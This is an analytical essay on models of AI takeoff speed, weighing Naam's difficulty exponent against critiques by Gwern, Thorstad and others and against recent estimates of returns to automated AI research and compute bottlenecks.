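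Naam's formula counts generations, so predicting the speed of a takeoff also requires knowing how long a generation lasts. Hertling, who agreed that a hard takeoff would not happen, tried to estimate this. He imagined a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that no other ability has suffered. Testing them all takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. The AI cannot test many ideas at once, because each copy of it would need another 10,000 computers. At that pace even k = 1 gives a soft takeoff, with one doubling every 1.4 years.

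Later rounds might be shorter, since smarter machines may work faster. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Chalmers's ever-faster computers meet both conditions, but Naam's machines with k = 2 do not meet the second. Shorter rounds would only bring them close to level 4 sooner.

If each round of self-improvement has a minimum length, as when new processors must spend a month in a factory, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, whatever k is. With k at one half, Naam's formula gives 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768, which is far faster than exponential growth, but every term is finite. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced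 chip-printing technology would take decades.

### If each generation keeps the last one's work

The ceiling in Naam's model comes from a further assumption that every designer starts from nothing. When k is 2, a machine of level 4 does 16 units of research in a generation, and a mind of level 4 takes 16 units to design. The machine therefore spends the whole generation repeating the research behind its own design. Real researchers build on what their predecessors found. If the machine inherits the 16 units that went into its own design, it needs only 9 more to design a mind of level 5.

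Let W be all the research done so far, and let the level it supports follow the same rule as before, W = I^k. The machines add to W at a rate proportional to their level, so dW/dt = cI, where c is a constant. Since dW/dt also equals kI^(k−1) × dI/dt, the level grows according to:

dI/dt = (c/k) × I^(2−k)

For k = 2 the exponent is zero, and the level rises at a constant rate forever. If designers again need one generation to go from level 1 to level 2, and each later generation adds research in proportion to its level, the levels run 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72. They reach 14 at the tenth generation, compared with just under 4 in the original model.

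| Difficulty of building level I | If each generation starts from nothing | If research accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | Faster than exponential, but always finite | Finite-time singularity |
| k = 1 | Doubles every generation | Exponential growth |
| k = 1.5 | Levels off at 8 | Grows as the square of time |
| k = 2 | Levels off at 4 | Grows in a straight line |
| k = 3 | Levels off at 2.83 | Grows as the square root of time |
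| Exponential | Levels off near 3.15 | Grows roughly as the logarithm of time |

There is therefore no ceiling once machines build on earlier work, but Naam's main conclusion still holds. Growth is slower than exponential in both versions for every k above 1.

The computer scientist Aaron Roth reached the same result in *Takeoff Speed* by modeling how much intelligence accumulated research produces. When he made intelligence proportional to research, which is k = 1, it grew to a number with more than 300 zeros after a thousand steps. When he made it proportional to the logarithm of research, which corresponds to exponential difficulty, it was still below 17 after a million steps and would take about 370 billion to reach 30. Roth concluded that an explosion would require AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

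One commenter replied that Roth was wrong to treat k = 1 as the extreme case, because a trick may make a machine 10% better instead of adding a fixed amount to its ability. If such tricks stay equally hard to find, the tenth doubling takes no more work than the first, and the accumulating model gives dI/dt proportional to I², which produces a finite-time singularity. Roth accepted that such gains made a strong feedback loop more plausible and said he had not thought of them.

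The pace of self-improvement therefore depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. *Why AI may not foom* sorts possible improvements into tiers, each doubling the quality of an AI's software. If every tier takes twice as much work as the last, the doubling time stays constant. Growth is slower than exponential if the work more than doubles, and faster if it less than doubles. In Naam's terms, each tier takes 2^k times as much work as the last, so k = 2 means every doubling is four times as hard as the one before. Naam took k = 2 from an analogy, and it can be tested only against the record of actual AI research.

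Even if the doubling time stayed constant, it might be long. The 2012 essay supposes that in 2080, after 80 years of work in the field, an AI matches all the world's AI researchers together. Each year it would add one year's worth of research to the existing 80, an increase of about 1.3%, and it would take about 58 years to double the quality of its software. An AI can therefore match everyone in its field without progress suddenly speeding up, because the field's own progress was never that fast.

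Some economists' models of AI research use nearly the same equation. Ord traces them to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, λ is 1 and the exponent becomes 2 − β, which gives the accumulating version of Naam's model with β in place of k. If researchers get in one another's way, λ is lower and a runaway is harder. With λ at one half, growth is faster than exponential only if β is below one half.

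All these results assume that the exponent is the same at every level, but it could vary. A new method might make improvements easier for a while before they become hard again. Ord warns that measurements over a limited range therefore count as evidence but can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

### When the computers multiply too

Both versions of the model keep the supply of computers fixed, as Naam acknowledged in the second post. The graph leaves out new hardware that arrives over time and the general speed-up from Moore's law, but it includes any hardware the AI designs for itself. Gwern objected that a powerful AI could simply use more computers.

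To add this effect to the formula, suppose that better hardware doubles the research a machine of a given level can do with each generation from the second on. With k at 2, the levels then run 1, 2, 4, 8, as they did for k = 1. With k at 3, they rise in the long run by about 41% per generation. Outside improvements in hardware therefore restore exponential growth for as long as the hardware keeps improving exponentially.

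Hertling thought cheaper hardware would bring a soft takeoff even if the machines never became smarter. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. The original 10,000 computers' worth of machines could then run 10,000 copies, or a single AI could think up to 10,000 times as fast. He pointed to chess, where very few people play at the highest level but millions of computers can run the best program. Naam's model tracks only how smart the best machine is, so it misses growth in the number of machines.

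Growth becomes more explosive if the machines also produce computers. The commenter who had corrected Roth pointed out that in standard economic models some output goes into research and some into more capital, here computers. The extra computers do more research, and the research makes all of them more productive. This loop leads to a finite-time singularity for any value of k, even 3 or 10, unless natural resources run short first. The commenter granted that the need to build machines and extract raw materials might make such a singularity take years rather than weeks. If so, Naam is still right to doubt a hard takeoff, but difficulty alone does not prevent a slower explosion.

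### How high the ceiling could be

Even if each generation starts from nothing and hardware stays fixed, the machines could end up far better at research than any individual. With k at 2, they approach four times the research ability of the entire team that built the first one, and that team might have thousands of members.

The ceiling also rises steeply as k falls towards 1. It is 8 for k = 1.5, 64 for k = 1.2, and 2,048 for k = 1.1. In the last case, the machines would already be more than 100 times as capable as the team after ten generations. Naam allowed for this, writing that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. But even at k = 1.1, difficulty grows faster than capability, and a 2,048-fold increase in capability would satisfy most people who expect a singularity.

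Nothing in the model implies that the ceiling is near the human level. Ord lists several things that might stop the growth, including limits on what any intelligence can do, on what silicon chips can do, and on what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing. Training data might also contain too little information about some subjects. These limits could be at very different levels of intelligence, so two intelligence explosions might not end at the same level.

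The speed of progress may also matter more than the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

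## Whether hard problems hold smarter machines back

Naam took his difficulty exponent from chemistry. Computational chemists began work in the 1950s, and by 2014 a dollar bought them trillions of times more computing power than it had then. Yet protein folding, the behavior of drugs inside the body and the design of new materials were still hard problems. Naam attributed this to the mathematics. Modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and he wrote that nobody bothers to do so for systems of more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead. The fastest ones, for which the amount of computation grows as N² for a system of size N, are also the least accurate.

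### What a trillion times more computing buys

A method's scaling is how fast its work grows with the size of the problem, N. If the work grows as N², a molecule ten times as large takes a hundred times as much work. The same rule shows how much larger a molecule chemists should have been able to handle with extra computing power.

| How the work grows | What a trillion times more computing allows |
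|---|---|
| N² | A system a million times as large |
| N³ | A system 10,000 times as large |
| N⁷ | A system about 50 times as large |
| Doubles with each added particle | About 40 more particles |

Naam's N² therefore does not explain his example. If the difficulty grew only as N², chemists who once modeled ten atoms could now model ten million to the same standard. They cannot, because the N² methods are too crude for many purposes. A method chemists often treat as their standard of accuracy scales as N⁷, and exact solutions scale exponentially. Naam was right that chemistry is hard, but the same analogy could have led him to set k at 7 instead of 2.

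Trying every route in the traveling salesman problem, Naam's other comparison, soon becomes impractical for any computer. Five cities allow 12 different round trips and ten allow 181,440. Twenty allow about 61 million billion, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. Cleverer methods skip most of the trips, but nobody knows one that is fast for every map, where "fast" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists call the problem NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for all its cases would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

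This kind of hardness concerns the worst case and a guaranteed answer. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 0.01% shorter. A driver could have used Helsgaun's tour as soon as he found it, but proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by a single computer.

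### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern thought that critics such as Naam had left much of their argument unstated, and wrote it out in eight steps. In his version, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small, so the best agent can handle only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It therefore earns only slightly larger rewards, which have small effects in the long run. An AI that became the best agent would change little, as would all AIs together, so there would be no singularity.

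Naam did not hold most of these views. He expected a tremendous amount of technological change, and his argument was about the work of designing a mind, not the rewards of having one. The eight steps are much closer to the views of Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former technology chief, whom Gwern quotes as claiming that people who push forward the boundary of computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in this way and that machines already play both far better than people. The same has since happened in mathematics. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company set one model to work on about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, with an average of three hours' computing per solution.

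Gwern attacks the first step by arguing that real problems rarely demand a perfect answer to the worst case. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Programs that solve other NP-hard problems are routine tools in computer security, because the cases that arise in practice are usually much easier than the worst ones. This badly weakens Naam's comparison with the traveling salesman problem, since an AI designing a better successor doesn't need to find the best possible one. It weakens his N² figure less, because that figure already described the computation needed for an approximation. Naam also warned that an approximate answer may be wrong, which is serious for a machine redesigning its own mind.

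Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as the speedup from a chip that does every step a thousand times faster. Two designers can therefore face the same scaling and still differ enormously in what they achieve. In Naam's recurrence, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the ceiling from 4 to 40 when k = 2, but only from 2.8 to about 9 when k = 3. A one-time gain only raises the ceiling, while computing power that keeps growing exponentially removes it, so Gwern's objection about hardware does the most damage to Naam's argument.

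Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. By his figures, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% of the points on average against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet people went to the moon. These examples show that diminishing returns can still have large consequences, so a flattening curve isn't necessarily harmless. They don't give any reason to doubt the curve Naam describes.

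The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson drew a different limit from the same field in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post. Above a low threshold, every computer can simulate every other one, only faster or slower. Aaronson therefore doubted that future AIs would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond a dog's. He pictured something more like a person who thinks 10,000 times as fast. Gwern's essay answers this well. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might in principle come to understand human civilization, but no such ant will ever exist, so we can learn very little from a limit on what is computable about what a mind can work out in its lifetime.

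### What happened to protein folding

Naam cited protein folding as an unsolved problem, and added in his second post that some important cases are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In principle, a computer could find the shape by simulating every atom. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead trained a neural network, AlphaFold 2, on the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured. The program also compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives, since parts of the chain that touch tend to evolve together.

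In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in an international contest to predict protein structures that the entrants had not seen. John Jumper and colleagues reported the result in *Nature* the following year. Leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

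Protein folding illustrates Gwern's first objection. Evolution discards proteins that fail to fold reliably, so natural proteins are far from the worst case, and their shapes follow patterns that a program can learn. AlphaFold 2 predicted those shapes without solving the Schrödinger equation, and the scaling laws Naam cited had little bearing on its success.

Later systems addressed related problems. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test it placed about three quarters of the small molecules within two ångströms of the right position. In 2025 researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. It came close to the accuracy of the best physical simulations and ran at least 1,000 times faster. Microsoft's BioEmu, from the same year,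 generates many of the shapes a single protein moves between.

Many of the problems on Naam's list are still hard. AlphaFold 3 mostly predicts static structures, and how a protein moves over time remains difficult to predict. Developing drugs is harder still, because a drug that fits its target perfectly may break down in the liver, fail to reach the right tissue or poison the heart by binding to another protein. The cost of finding new drugs rose for decades even as computing became cheaper. Progress on protein structures also depended on an archive of about 170,000 structures, measured in laboratories over half a century. A machine trying to design a better mind would have no such archive of superhuman minds to learn from, so it would have to find out by experiment what works.

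### Faster methods and the floors beneath them

Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, takes up most of the computing in modern AI. The textbook method needs n³ multiplications for n-by-n grids, or eight when n is 2. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts that Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, but found a method that needs only seven. A large grid can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller grids, so the saving repeats at every scale and the work grows only as n^2.81. Over the next half century, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

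In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues have since found a simpler proof and formalized it in the proof checker Lean (*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, 2026). In November an OpenAI model proved that the exponent cannot go any lower. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) says that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

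The proof of the lower bound on matrix multiplication relies on a simpler task, checking whether a list contains a repeated item. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that faster matrix multiplication would allow many networks that perform this check to be compressed into one, making them smaller than such networks can be. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the paper also settles a question from the early 1970s that OpenAI had not mentioned. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the paper shows that the number of logic gates needed for the check must grow faster than the list. Earlier proofs for comparable problems had shown only that the number of gates in general circuits must grow at least in proportion to the input. People usually call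 a problem hard because many clever attempts to solve it have failed, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

The exponent of 2.25 can't be compared directly with the 2 in Naam's N², which he called "far worse than linear", because n is the length of the grid's side and each grid contains n² numbers. If N stands for the count of numbers in a grid, the work grows as N^1.125, which is close to linear. For a grid of a million numbers, n is 1,000 and n^2.25 is about 5.6 million, or fewer than six operations per number. The textbook method takes 1,000 per number.

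The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, shows how little work a better formula may save. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n samples. OpenAI improved on this in October, and *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) enlarged the saving to a factor of (log n)^0.003, which is less than 1% for a million samples. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November an OpenAI model reduced the work to about n times the square root of log n, and proved that no circuit which only adds and rescales its inputs can do better. For a million samples, the new formula gives a step count about 4.5 times smaller, before counting any extra work per step.

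The matrix result gives Naam's view some support. A machine that depends on matrix multiplication found the best possible exponent for it, so machines can't improve themselves further by lowering that exponent. The discovery also hasn't made any AI faster. Zvi reports that nobody has found a practical case where the new method outperforms existing ones.

The gap between formula and practice is widest for 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices, called variables, can meet a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Gwern had warned that many claims of hardness rest on unproved conjectures. One such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the work needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds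 of published results had relied on it, though they consider a weaker hypothesis still plausible. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, even with his improvements, Anthropic's method would start to beat the older ones only at 2^8,600,000,000 variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

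### From a task to a mind

Naam extended his argument from molecules to minds "by analogy", which is a poor guide to difficulty. For a 2-by-2 grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each formula has more than six billion terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in fewer than two thousand steps. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's version as showing that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Since changing only the signs in a formula can make an easy problem intractable, the resemblance between chemistry and mind design is very weak evidence that they are similarly hard.

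The analogy also leaves N undefined for a mind. Suppose N is the number of connections in a neural network and the work of designing it grows as N². If research ability rises in proportion to N, then k is 2, as Naam assumed. If ability rises as the square of N, k is 1 and the ceiling in his model disappears. If ability rises only as the square root of N, k is 4. Everything Naam wrote about chemistry is consistent with all three values of k.

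Aaronson had guessed in his post that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", partly because he had seen in his field how long a clearly stated problem can go unsolved. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was difficult. That criticism also applies to Naam's exponent. Complexity theory does set limits on every mind, and even a superhuman machine will be unable to compute the permanent of a large enough grid exactly. But designing a better mind is not that kind of problem, because nobody has defined the input or what would count as a correct answer.

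The closest well-defined problem is training a neural network, or finding the settings that minimize its errors. Gwern lists it as a hard problem, along with the traveling salesman problem. Engineers train networks anyway by accepting settings that are good enough, and the models that proved the theorems of 2026 were trained this way. Nobody can show that any of these models is the best network of its size, just as nobody could at first show that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest.

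## Measured returns to AI research

Several research groups have tried to replace Naam's analogy with data. They use Charles Jones's 1995 growth model to estimate an equivalent of Naam's difficulty exponent from the record of AI research.

### The returns parameter

In this model, A stands for software efficiency. If better methods let engineers train an equally good system with half the computing, A has doubled. E stands for research effort, which covers people, the computers that run experiments, and any AI systems that help. Efficiency improves according to:

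dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β, so effort has to keep rising to hold that rate steady. The returns parameter, r, is the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

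If AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so E grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency adds more research effort than the next doubling requires, and slows down if r is below 1. When λ is 1, β takes the place of Naam's k, so r is 1/k and his k of 2 corresponds to an r of 0.5.

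| r | Naam's k (if λ = 1) | Time each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Twice as long as the one before |
| 1 | 1 | The same as the one before |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 11% less than the one before |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 28% less than the one before |

A can rise without AI becoming more intelligent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700. An engineer who uses them to rebuild GPT-2 gets a model that trains much faster but is no more intelligent than the original. Ord raised this objection to the standard model but still regards the model as a rough lower bound, because automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability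 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines separate returns for efficiency and for capability.

### Estimates from the record of AI software

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared these rates in March 2025 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers as the measure of effort. They concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Headcount is a crude measure of effort because it leaves out the computers used for experiments. If those multiplied faster than researchers did, total effort grew faster than headcount, and r is lower than this method gives.

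In a study for Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Eth, Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan, Winter and their colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, fully automated AI research would speed up tenfold within about 18 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. That is a much greater acceleration than anything in Naam's model, but it would take far longer to build up than the day or two that Vinge thought possible.

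Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, exactly on the boundary. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and most of the other authors are academic economists. They assumed that efficiency triples every year, and that research effort does too, since the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. But they also list other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, and r changes a great deal from one to the next. Dividing the logarithm of each gain by the logarithm of 3 gives these values:

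| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main stage of training, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (main stage of training, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (main stage of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

If effort only doubled every year, each value of r would be more than 50% higher. If effort has recently grown much faster, r is lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. But nobody can calculate how fast total effort is growing, because no company publishes how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI labor.

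Naam's 0.5 is therefore within the range consistent with the data, though below the central estimates. The data also come from a short period, and some of the gains made in it cannot be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two such gains, which came from removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

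### Fishing in a deep pond

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the general record of science already counts heavily against an explosion. In the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He gives five reasons: such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence; good ideas get harder to find; a single bottleneck can slow the whole process; energy, capital and the size of atoms set physical limits; and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

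Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are shrewder and swim deeper. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% after inflation, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly. In medicine, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s. People call this decline Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards), and Naam has used it to argue that research slows even as its tools improve.

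Drug discovery is a poor model for self-improving software, because a new drug does not help chemists find the next one. A new drug also has to go through years of trials in patients and offer something that existing drugs don't, while programmers can try out many software ideas in hours. Eroom's law does support the narrower point that speeding up one part of research, such as chemists' calculations, may achieve little if the slow parts stay slow.

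Thorstad's best-known example, Moore's law, counts against his argument once r is calculated for it. He reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers needed eighteen times the research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Effort therefore doubled just over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which puts r at about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but if chips had been doing the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

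Thorstad anticipates this argument and replies that ideas would get harder to find for an AI too, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from who works on them. That is true, and β already allows for it. But in automated AI research, each advance also adds to the research workforce. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the size of r, which can't be determined from a general tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

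His fifth reason relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. The chess and Go results are in Elo points, so they share the weakness of Felten's chess example. Thorstad's second argument, which avoids that problem, is that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to confuse A with intelligence, but it does not show that the loop will fail, because a growing supply of equally clever researchers can also speed up research.

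### Chalmers, Bostrom and a single point on the curve

Thorstad also examined the arguments for a singularity and found little in them about growth rates. Chalmers had assumed that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, though Chalmers thought Turing's design abilities were only a little greater than average. Thorstad objected that this was a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argued that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

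In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modeled a machine's rate of progress as the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He then assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In the resulting model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. To support the assumption, Bostrom supposed that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and improvements in software.

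Thorstad correctly points out that the effort was not constant and that capacity is not intelligence, but the first point weakens the argument less than he suggests. If effort had been constant, steady doubling would mean that β is zero and r is infinite. Accounting for the eighteenfold rise in effort lowers r to about 5, still well above the threshold.

The objection to the Turing example is harder to answer. A measurement at one point on a curve cannot show what happens further along, and Thorstad accepts that early research often brings constant or rising returns. The estimates of r for AI software have the same limitation because they cover only a few years of a young field.

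### Waiting for experiments

Thorstad illustrates a bottleneck with an algorithm that can never run more than ten times as fast, because one tenth of its work cannot be sped up. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of released models and the rest for experiments and other work.

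Hertling made an early form of this objection in 2014, when he calculated that an AI testing one idea at a time would need 1.4 years to test 1,000. Thinking faster would not help this AI, because it spends its time waiting for results. It could save time by guessing better which ideas will work. If it needed to test only the 100 most promising, it would finish in seven weeks. It could also test each idea on a small copy of itself. If each copy were a hundredth of its size, it could run 100 tests at once and finish all 1,000 in five days.

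Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu generalized the problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computers by thinking harder, and progress explodes if r is above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, the supply of computers limits what researchers can achieve, however many there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find, and in that case human researchers could start one without help.

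Between these cases, when σ is exactly 1, r times the weight of thinking in research has to exceed 1. Economists often estimate such a weight from the input's share of costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If a third is the right weight, r would have to be above 3, higher than any value in the table of estimates.

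Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from changes in the relative price of labor and computing, with inconclusive results. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that limits on computing would prevent an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a very large one, which suggests that experiments do have to grow this way. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods might let them extrapolate more.

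AI systems are also getting better at choosing experiments. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those its researchers had made during AI projects. Its 2025 models chose better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Better choices help narrow down Hertling's 1,000 ideas, but someone still has to test the ones that remain.

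Scarce computing might also weaken the loop by limiting the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until engineers have a bigger computer to run it on. Past efficiency gains came while the computing used for training grew four- to fivefold a year, so an r estimated from those years may be too high for a world in which only the software improves.

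### How much AI already adds

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a different test for the present, when AI does only part of the work. It uses an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency, and with r at 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%.

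Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have made them nine times as productive.

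Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but they also think the benefit of each new point is rising. Their conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 1.9, the top of Epoch AI's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, so 9% would be enough. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

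Naam returned to the question with the new data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he wrote that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is just to sustain itself. That is a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%. He pointed to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models working without human help completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a project of twenty such tasks in a row would succeed about 5% of the time if nobody corrected any failures.

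In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared newer records from Google and OpenAI. It found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Chan and colleagues cite very different figures from Anthropic. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. Anthropic's figures allow for some human guidance, which Naam's do not. Both describe how much of the research AI can do now, while r determines what happens once AI can do all of it.

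METR has also measured returns directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then tested whether six AI models could improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained 1% and 1.5%, which people could have achieved for roughly $2,500 and $3,750. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

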